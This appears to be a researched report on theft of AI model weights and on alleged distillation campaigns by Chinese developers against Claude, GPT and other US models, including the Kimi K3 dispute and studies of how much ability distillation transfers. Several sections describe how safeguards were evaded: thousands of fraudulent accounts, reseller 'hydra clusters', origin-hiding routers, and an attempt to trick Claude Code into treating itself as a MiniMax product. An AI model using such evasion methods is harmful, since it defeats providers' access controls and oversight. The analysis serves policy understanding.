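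The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That is evidence against a well-run Chinese intelligence operation, but if a disorganised employee could copy documents for eleven months, a trained spy could presumably have taken more.

OpenAI has had at least two incidents. In one of them, in 2023, a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into its internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, again know-how rather than weights, according to AI Frontiers.

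The second incident led to an arrest in October 2026. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The criminal complaint doesn't explain what the engineer might have wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

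Two other developers had security lapses in 2025, according to a commentary in AI Frontiers. In January, security researchers found a backdoor into DeepSeek's databases. In July, a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal language models at the American company xAI. The commentary mentions no theft of weights in either case.

RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of the weights of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports that a Meta model leaked in March 2023 and that a Mistral model, close to GPT-4 in performance, leaked in January 2024.

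There appears to be no publicly known case of a foreign state or rival company stealing a leading closed model's weights, but one could still have happened. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

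## What have foreign developers been found to do?

Distillation leaves more evidence than stealing weights, because every question passes through the provider's servers. The provider can search months of traffic for accounts that behave alike. The public record is therefore fairly detailed, but nearly all of it comes from American AI companies and the US government, which have published totals and conclusions without most of the underlying data.

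### The accusations of February 2026

OpenAI began complaining in private soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 the company sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences.

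According to Reuters' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees developing ways to reach its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

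Google's threat-intelligence group reported a campaign of about 100,000 prompts against Google's models. Mahmood, a policy analyst who gave written testimony to the same House committee in April, lists Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have accused Chinese developers of distillation.

Anthropic published much larger figures on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had high confidence in all three attributions, which it based on network addresses, metadata (the technical details that accompany each request) and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same actors.

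Anthropic also had to infer what the traffic was for. Its example of a typical prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any customer might send that once, but Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Some of the requests are hard to explain as ordinary use. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces a substitute for hidden reasoning traces. They also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, as a developer would for reinforcement learning. In other requests, they asked for politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted for teaching its own models to steer conversations away from censored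 topics.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The 13 million exchanges were so numerous and repetitive that they are poorly explained by a company only wanting a good coding assistant, though such a company might also switch to a new model quickly.

### Alibaba, and the total

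The White House took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said distillation let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*).

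In a letter on 10 June, Anthropic made its largest accusation, that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had set up nearly 25,000 false accounts and used them between 22 April and 5 June for over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* names the recipients as Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

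| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities sought | What Anthropic bases the attribution on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | Metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |
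| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | Operators' affiliation with Alibaba and Qwen |

The four figures add up to 45.35 million. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, gives a headline total of 44.8 million in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The difference probably comes from rounding. Anthropic's three February figures add up to 16.55 million, which it described as "over 16 million", and adding the fourth figure, 28.8 million, to 16 million gives 44.8 million. All the figures are minimums and cover different periods, and SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified them.

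Alibaba makes up nearly two-thirds of the total, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the four, about a third of 1%. The Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days, or about 26 a day per account. A busy programmer could send that many, so a provider that checked accounts one by one might notice nothing wrong.

An exchange can be a one-line reply or a long piece of code, so the counts don't show how much training text each company collected. They also don't show how much of that text each company used.

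### Transfer stations

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Developers in China can still buy access from a transfer station, a grey-market reseller with accounts at American providers. The reseller forwards the customer's question from one of its own accounts and sends back the answer, so the provider sees the reseller's details instead of the customer's.

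The larger resellers spread their traffic over so many accounts that when one is banned, another takes its place. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ones from unrelated customers. It calls such networks "hydra clusters".

The American security agencies' advisory of September 2026 describes Chinese companies using a combination of providers' own APIs, cloud companies and aggregators (services that offer many models through one connection). Their software switches routes automatically when a provider blocks one. Some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers to save money. Some also tested the quality of the answers to detect whether a provider had started to tamper with them.

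SCSP points out that using a transfer station doesn't prove that a customer is distilling. Many people in China presumably just want help with their code. Even inside a company that does distil, some traffic may be ordinary work. The agencies say that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for its own software development, and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

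### The September advisory

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI went further than any company had in a joint advisory published on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named six developers and alleged that the six had together extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, in millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024.

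| Company | Period | Main US sources | Abilities sought | Own models said to have gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Legal work, writing, answering questions, acting as an agent | R1, V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Software engineering, mathematics, training methods | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation | Qwen family |
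| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning, software engineering | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 family | Coding, acting as an agent | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | | |

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation.

The agencies' findings broadly agree with the companies' accusations. This makes the accusations somewhat more credible, since the NSA has access to intelligence that the companies don't, but the agencies may have relied on what the companies told them. For most of the six developers, the agencies give dates, model names and abilities, but no evidence that a reader could check.

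### Do the dates fit?

Parts of the advisory conflict with public release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 listed American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but most of the 12 did not exist when R1 and V3 first came out. DeepSeek later updated both models under similar names, so the agencies might have meant the later versions.

| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed US models already available |
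|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | January 2025 | The same two |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Also Claude 3.7, the Gemini 2.5 previews, the small GPT-4 models and, for six days, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Also Grok 4 and, for about two weeks, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Also Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The table assumes that "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" in the advisory mean the GPT-4.1 versions, which came out in April 2025. *On Kimi K3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, lists the main releases in the same order, with R1-0528 before GPT-5, and V3.1 and V3.2 after it.

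So GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have helped to train later versions of V3, but no version of R1. Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025, which is too late to count as mid-2025. The advisory makes sense only if "V3" includes V3.2 and the campaign lasted several months longer than the agencies say.

This matters most for the January 2025 version of R1, the model that alarmed investors and Washington. Of the listed models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have helped to train it, and neither has R1's distinctive skill of writing a long reasoning trace before it answers. OpenAI's o1 had that skill and was already on sale, but it isn't on the list. Mahmood says that DeepSeek described in a paper how it used external data to improve R1, though external data need not come from a rival's model.

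The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem, because one of the alleged sources for M2 came out after the model did. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. An update to M2 in December could explain the discrepancy. The list of alleged sources for Moonshot includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so Moonshot could have trained on that model's answers without forbidden access.

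These look like careless summaries of real investigations, in which the agencies used one name for a whole series of models. They don't undermine the finding of large-scale access, which Anthropic had reported separately and in more detail, but they are a good reason not to rely on the advisory alone as evidence that one particular model helped to train another.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most disputed claim of that kind concerns Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale, covert distillation aimed at Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful widely available model. He also accused it of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 incorporated Fable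 5's outputs.

Another official, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, called it a "heist" of American intellectual property. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer made similar claims. But OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT.

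Moonshot's side based its objection on timing. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 37 days before K3, but was available for only about 18 of those days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, and that the company suspended it for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Access returned on 1 July.

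Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked on X that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days and deserved a Guinness World Record, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Xian counted only the days after access returned. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, also objected that the timing did not fit.

The timing rules out a major role for Fable 5 in K3's pre-training, which comes first and takes weeks or months, but Fable 5 could have contributed to the fine-tuning at the end. Eighteen days would have been long enough to collect the answers, since the daily rate Anthropic reported for the Alibaba campaign would yield about 11.5 million exchanges in that time. Moonshot would also have had to clean the data, train on it and test the result before 16 July, which would have been rushed but perhaps possible.

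K3's behaviour suggests that Claude's outputs influenced it. Thezvi collected reports from early users. One found that K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten, and another noticed that its reasoning ended with decisions about formatting, as Claude's does. The researcher Jan Betley reported that K3, like Claude, gave a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the question was about investing in Anthropic.

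None of this shows that the habits came from Fable 5 in particular. Moonshot had allegedly collected over 3.4 million exchanges with earlier Claude models by February, and those could have produced the same habits. Claude's writing is also common on the internet, so any developer might collect it by accident.

Even some people who think Moonshot did distil Claude doubt that distillation explains K3's performance. Thezvi thought distillation, probably in large part from Fable 5, clearly contributed but was "nothing close to the whole story". K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index of general ability was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so there was no sudden jump to explain. Gavin Leech guessed that distillation from Claude accounted for 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, also said distillation couldn't explain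 away K3's performance, although his employer has an interest in the opposite conclusion.

In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI stated as fact that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. They gave no amount or dates and did not address the 18 days. Moonshot quite likely used Claude's outputs somewhere in K3's development. The more specific claim about Fable 5 may also be true, but the public case for it still rests mainly on the US government's word.

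Critics also disputed the word "theft". Shen quotes several AI experts who called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. On that view, a company that collects Claude's answers through false accounts has broken Claude's terms of use, which is a lesser charge than stealing property.

### China's reply

The Chinese government first responded directly to the K3 accusation in July, in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The two positions are compatible, but a government confident in its denial would have less need for the second argument.

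China responded to the September advisory within a day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson said that distillation is a common and neutral technique by which models learn from one another, that American companies use it too, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. The spokesperson added that China would take countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July, the ministry had claimed that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models.

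The ministry is right about distillation, and its accusers agree. Kratsios described legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation, and the agencies called it useful. They object to the false accounts and disguised locations, which the ministry's argument leaves out. The comparison with American companies is also weaker than it sounds, because DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits them to train on its answers, while Anthropic forbids Chinese companies to use Claude at all.

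Chen and Li make a stronger point when they complain that the agencies published no evidence. The accused companies could help settle this by explaining how they obtained their training data, but they have said little. Xian's joke was about the timing of K3, not the 3.4 million earlier exchanges. Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about chip supply, according to SCSP.

### State direction and dependence

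There is good evidence that people at Chinese AI companies used American models on a large scale in ways the providers had forbidden. OpenAI and Anthropic each linked accounts to employees of these companies, and Anthropic described the traffic in some detail. Both have a motive to make these accusations, since they compete with the companies they accuse and Anthropic also campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports, but it would be risky for either to invent such a specific charge.

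The evidence that the Chinese government directed any of this is much thinner. NSA, CISA and FBI say only that the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". In US intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of about 55 to 80%, and a government can know about and welcome a practice without ordering it. SCSP finds documented state use of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but only indirect ties to the state for MiniMax and Moonshot. CNAS reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek. These cases show that the state benefits from finished models, which it could do without having had any part in the distillation.

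The agencies also claim, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development. That doesn't follow, because a company will go to a lot of trouble for something that saves it six months, even if it could have managed without it. Anthropic counted 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, which is too few to support such a claim about that company, though DeepSeek may have taken much more from other providers.

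The history of the gap between the two countries' models doesn't fit the claim very well either. SCSP uses Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. It estimates from the chart that the Chinese lag shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025. Most of the catching up happened before the campaigns the agencies describe had properly begun, and the gap widened while several were under way. But earlier distillation might have gone unnoticed, and the Chinese companies might have fallen further behind without distillation. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores don't show how much of a company's progress came from a rival's model and how much from its own engineers.

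## How much ability does copying transfer?

A company that trains a model on millions of Claude's answers doesn't automatically get one as good as Claude. In early experiments with this method, called distillation, the trained models imitated the style of the original models without becoming much more capable. Later distilled models improved a great deal at mathematics and science, and analysts now disagree about how much of China's progress in AI comes from distillation.

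### From style to reasoning

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this kind of imitation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on 300,000 to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. The fine-tuned models seemed good at first, and human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

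The student models did much less well on benchmarks. When the researchers increased the imitation data for a 13-billion-parameter student from 25 million tokens to 150 million, its scores in general knowledge, programming and school mathematics hardly changed. The students had copied ChatGPT's confident tone and orderly layout, which impressed raters who didn't check every fact. Starting from a better base model helped far more than adding imitation data. Students did improve at a narrow task when the researchers collected answers specifically for it.

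Both teacher and student models have changed since then. ChatGPT in 2023 usually gave an answer with a short explanation, while a reasoning trace may run to thousands of words, including wrong turns and corrections. The base models used as students are now trained on far more mathematics and code. Such a model may have most of the knowledge it needs to solve a hard problem but tend to answer without working through it at length.

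A small amount of distilled text can improve a model's reasoning. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* reports that fewer than 920 distilled examples made a base model better at reasoning than versions trained only by reinforcement learning. The distilled model used more logical connecting words and looked at problems from several angles. So few examples can't contain much mathematics, and the model was probably learning to use what it already knew. If so, Gudibande and colleagues were right that the base model matters, and a rival still needs a good one to gain much from distillation.

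### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

When DeepSeek released R1, it also published smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares four of them, all built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models, using three tests: AIME, an American maths competition for strong secondary-school students; MATH, which contains competition problems of mixed difficulty; and GPQA, which contains multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science.

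| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The largest student therefore does nearly as much calculation per token as R1, but takes up about a twentieth of the space. On AIME it scored 7.2 percentage points below R1, a gap of about two of the 30 problems set each year. The Frontier Model Forum describes distillation as transferring skills with "minimal performance loss", which is roughly right for this student's mathematics, but the smallest student's AIME score was nearly two-thirds lower than R1's.

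How good a small student looks depends heavily on the test. The 1.5B model kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, because many MATH problems are easy enough for a weak model. GPQA scores also make it look better than it is, because random guessing among four options scores about 25%. R1 scored 46.5 points above guessing, the 32B student 37.1 and the 1.5B student only 8.8. The 32B student therefore kept about 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, and the 1.5B student less than a fifth.

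A developer that reported only its MATH scores could make a poor copy look close to the original. Even the 32B student's results don't show how well it would write a large program or recall obscure facts. DeepSeek also had an easier job than a rival would, since it owned the teacher model, R1, and could read all of its reasoning.

More recent experiments confirm that the gain depends heavily on the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter student model that learned from commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It solved 3% of the school word problems in GSM8K after training only on questions and answers, and 52 to 55% after training on the commercial models' reasoning. On the harder MATH problems, training on the reasoning added only one to five percentage points to its score of 11%. The student may have learned mainly to work step by step, which is enough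 for easy word problems but not for most competition problems.

A student model can sometimes match its teacher. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes a way to build the teacher's preferences into the student's reinforcement learning. The average score of a student with 4 billion parameters rose from 46.3 to 59.0 on mathematics tests, level with its 8-billion-parameter teacher. A student with 1.7 billion parameters gained only about half as much.

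*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that similarity between teacher and student matters more than the teacher's strength. When the teacher was a version of the student improved by reinforcement learning, students recovered on average 85% of the teacher's 7.55-point gain on coding tasks. A Chinese developer that distils Claude has a much less similar teacher. The developer also can't get Claude's probabilities for every word its student writes, which the paper's method requires.

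### A saving of several times, perhaps

All these experiments were small by frontier standards. Epoch AI nevertheless tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves a large developer. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

Some of the evidence comes from models distilled from R1. Without distillation, a model would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to match their GPQA scores, and hundreds of times as much or more to match their MATH scores. Epoch AI finds this difference suspicious and thinks individual benchmarks exaggerate the benefit, so it also looked for models with a wider range of abilities.

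The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so this suggests a sixfold saving in compute. Epoch AI treats that as an upper limit on what distillation saved, because distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training.

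Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models could plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test factual recall.

These figures measure different things. Olmo 3 needed less training text, while the mini models have fewer parameters, and Epoch AI says it isn't clear how much compute either saves. The Olmo figure also omits the compute used to produce the synthetic data, which according to Interconnects took millions of hours of chip time, though a rival could produce such data on an American provider's chips.

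Even if the estimate is right, distillation wouldn't let a smaller developer match a much larger one. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation makes that compute four times as effective. The leader would still have two and a half times as much effective compute. The leader can also distil its own models, including unreleased ones, so the rival catches up only to the extent that distillation helps it more than it helps the leader.

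Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. It also expects that developers who want strong reasoning will need to run their own large-scale reinforcement learning.

### Enough text, but of what?

The accused companies probably had enough text. Interconnects estimates that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February 2026 came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, and that MiniMax collected most of them. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and CNAS cites an Epoch estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion to fine-tune R1 itself. Gudibande and colleagues' largest dataset was about a thousandth the size of Interconnects' lower estimate, which is another reason not to apply their results to what the companies could do now.

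The estimate for the campaigns assumes that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. That is plausible for long coding sessions but far too high for short questions. Much of the text in coding sessions may also be the customer's own files. If the average were 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 16 billion tokens, still two and a half times the amount of R1 fine-tuning data.

An even split of the Interconnects estimate among the three companies would give each 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data. CNAS exaggerates when it says that even the divided total would exceed that data "by orders of magnitude". But MiniMax made nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek less than 1%.

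At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.5 billion to 3.75 billion tokens. The top of that range is close to the 4 billion tokens that are enough to distil R1, so the data could have been useful if it was mostly good reasoning. But in some of the exchanges DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers or rewrite politically sensitive questions, which makes a large effect unlikely. Interconnects says the effect on DeepSeek's next model would probably be negligible and that a small team was probably experimenting.

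Interconnects argues that the campaigns together collected enough text to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. It calls a tenfold increase in Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data "very reasonable".

### Is distillation central or just a good start?

CNAS makes a fuller case than NSA, CISA and FBI that distillation is central to Chinese AI development. It argues that well-funded, technically skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation unless it was worthwhile. It quotes Wang Xiang, a Fudan University researcher, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and cites a former ByteDance engineer who seemed to confirm that distillation was widespread. It also notes that China's industry for expert-written training data is relatively undeveloped, which suggests that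 developers get such data from American models instead.

This is good evidence that distillation is useful and common, but not that it is indispensable. A company may choose Claude's answers over those of human experts because they're cheaper and quicker to get. China has plenty of mathematicians and programmers who could write worked solutions if developers had to pay for them, although building an industry to do this would take time.

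The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* also calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models. It draws on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, including work by researchers linked to the military. The papers describe how to distil the reasoning of frontier models, and some discuss how to avoid detection. They are better evidence of intent than of how much any leading commercial model gained from distillation.

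Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers rely on distillation more than those inside large technology groups, which can use data from their other businesses. It says Anthropic had not yet caught any of the large groups. Anthropic has since made its biggest accusation against Alibaba, one of those groups, so companies with their own data may still be tempted to distill.

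Nathan Lambert of Interconnects and the Allen Institute for AI thinks the effect is real but overstated. In *How distillation is used today*, he says that developers mainly use a stronger model's answers to start teaching their own model a new skill. For example, a developer whose model is bad at research-level physics can fine-tune it on a first set of solutions from a frontier model, but must then produce and filter more examples and carry out extensive reinforcement learning.

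How much a model gains from reinforcement learning depends on how capable it is at the start. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and learns little from those it never solves. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the model will solve only 1.6% of the problems at least once. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises that chance to 5%, it will solve 56% of them. The model then has far more successes to learn from, and the developer may no longer need the teacher.

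*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in controlled tests on small models, distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either alone. But a developer can also skip distillation. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by reinforcement learning alone. It learned to reason, though less efficiently than the version that began with worked examples. R1-Zero may still have benefited from American models, since its pre-training web text probably included some of their answers.

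Lambert also says that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Developers of open models have struggled to improve their training by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller, unexpected model works best. He believes that distillation matters less than it used to because reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of a model's final performance. Lambert develops open models that learn from other models' outputs, so he has a professional interest in the practice remaining acceptable, but his account of how the training works fits the experiments.

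The line between distillation and reinforcement learning may not be so sharp, though. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning is a form of distillation when a stronger model writes the practice problems. The student finds its own solutions, but the stronger model's knowledge of physics limits what the student can learn from the problems. A developer that got its problems from Claude would still depend on Claude, even if it never copied any of Claude's solutions.

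The two sides disagree more about how long a developer would need to replace distillation than about how it works. A set of starting examples might be a tiny part of the training and still save months, but it would save little time if the developer could get similar examples from an open-weight model or its own staff.

### Why no outsider can settle it

CNAS explains that outside analysts can't measure the effect of distilled data by training the same Chinese model twice, once with the data and once without. They would need the developer's base model from before the distilled data went in, its private training data and the distilled answers, whose records are scattered across several American providers. The two training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

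The accused companies have more of what they would need to measure how much the distilled data helped, and could at least run a smaller version of the experiment. They have little reason to publish the result, because they would have to admit collecting the data even if it made no difference. A big difference would also confirm the accusation.

One experiment would not settle the question for long, because copying methods change. Developers began by collecting reasoning traces and now also use stronger models as graders. CNAS notes that a grader probably has quite a different effect on problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve than on problems that take 10 million. Smaller controlled experiments could still provide useful reference points, but researchers would have to extrapolate from them to models hundreds of times larger.

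### The gap between American and Chinese models

Without that experiment, people often look at how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI measures this gap with its capabilities index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used the same method to estimate the position of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tests models itself. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, gives a more recent figure.

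| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese and US models, June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 and US models, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
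| scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 and US models, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| China Daily | Leading Chinese and US models, October 2026 | About 3% |

Percentage gaps can't be converted directly into months, because a 3% difference in a score may represent very little progress or a great deal, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. The two estimates for K3 show how much the choice of index matters. Coding and agentic tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is particularly good at coding.

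CAISI found a similar problem with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's tests. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4 look bad.

V4 was within six percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on GPQA and on all three mathematics competitions. It was much further behind on tests with non-public questions. On PortBench, in which models translate programs between programming languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, the scores were 46% and 79%. On a set of hacking challenges, they were 32% and 71%.

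A later government evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only hacking. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute had argued that K3 disproved the usual view of a six-to-eight-month lag. The hacking results suggest he was wrong about at least one important skill.

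Still, the gap seems to have narrowed for open-weight models, and many of the best ones are Chinese. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### What a narrowing gap can't show

One would expect distillation to produce uneven scores like V4's, since mathematics and coding may be easier to copy than abstract reasoning. But CNAS, though it considers distillation central, warns that a company would get the same pattern by focusing its limited resources on the skills customers pay for. Training towards well-known benchmarks could also produce it.

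The Decoder sees K3's weak hacking results as support for the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude. Distillation could explain them, partly because American providers block many requests for help with hacking, so a company that distilled their models would collect fewer examples. But Moonshot may simply have put less work into hacking than into coding. Chinese models are also not always weak at hacking. In April, a White House memorandum said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1.

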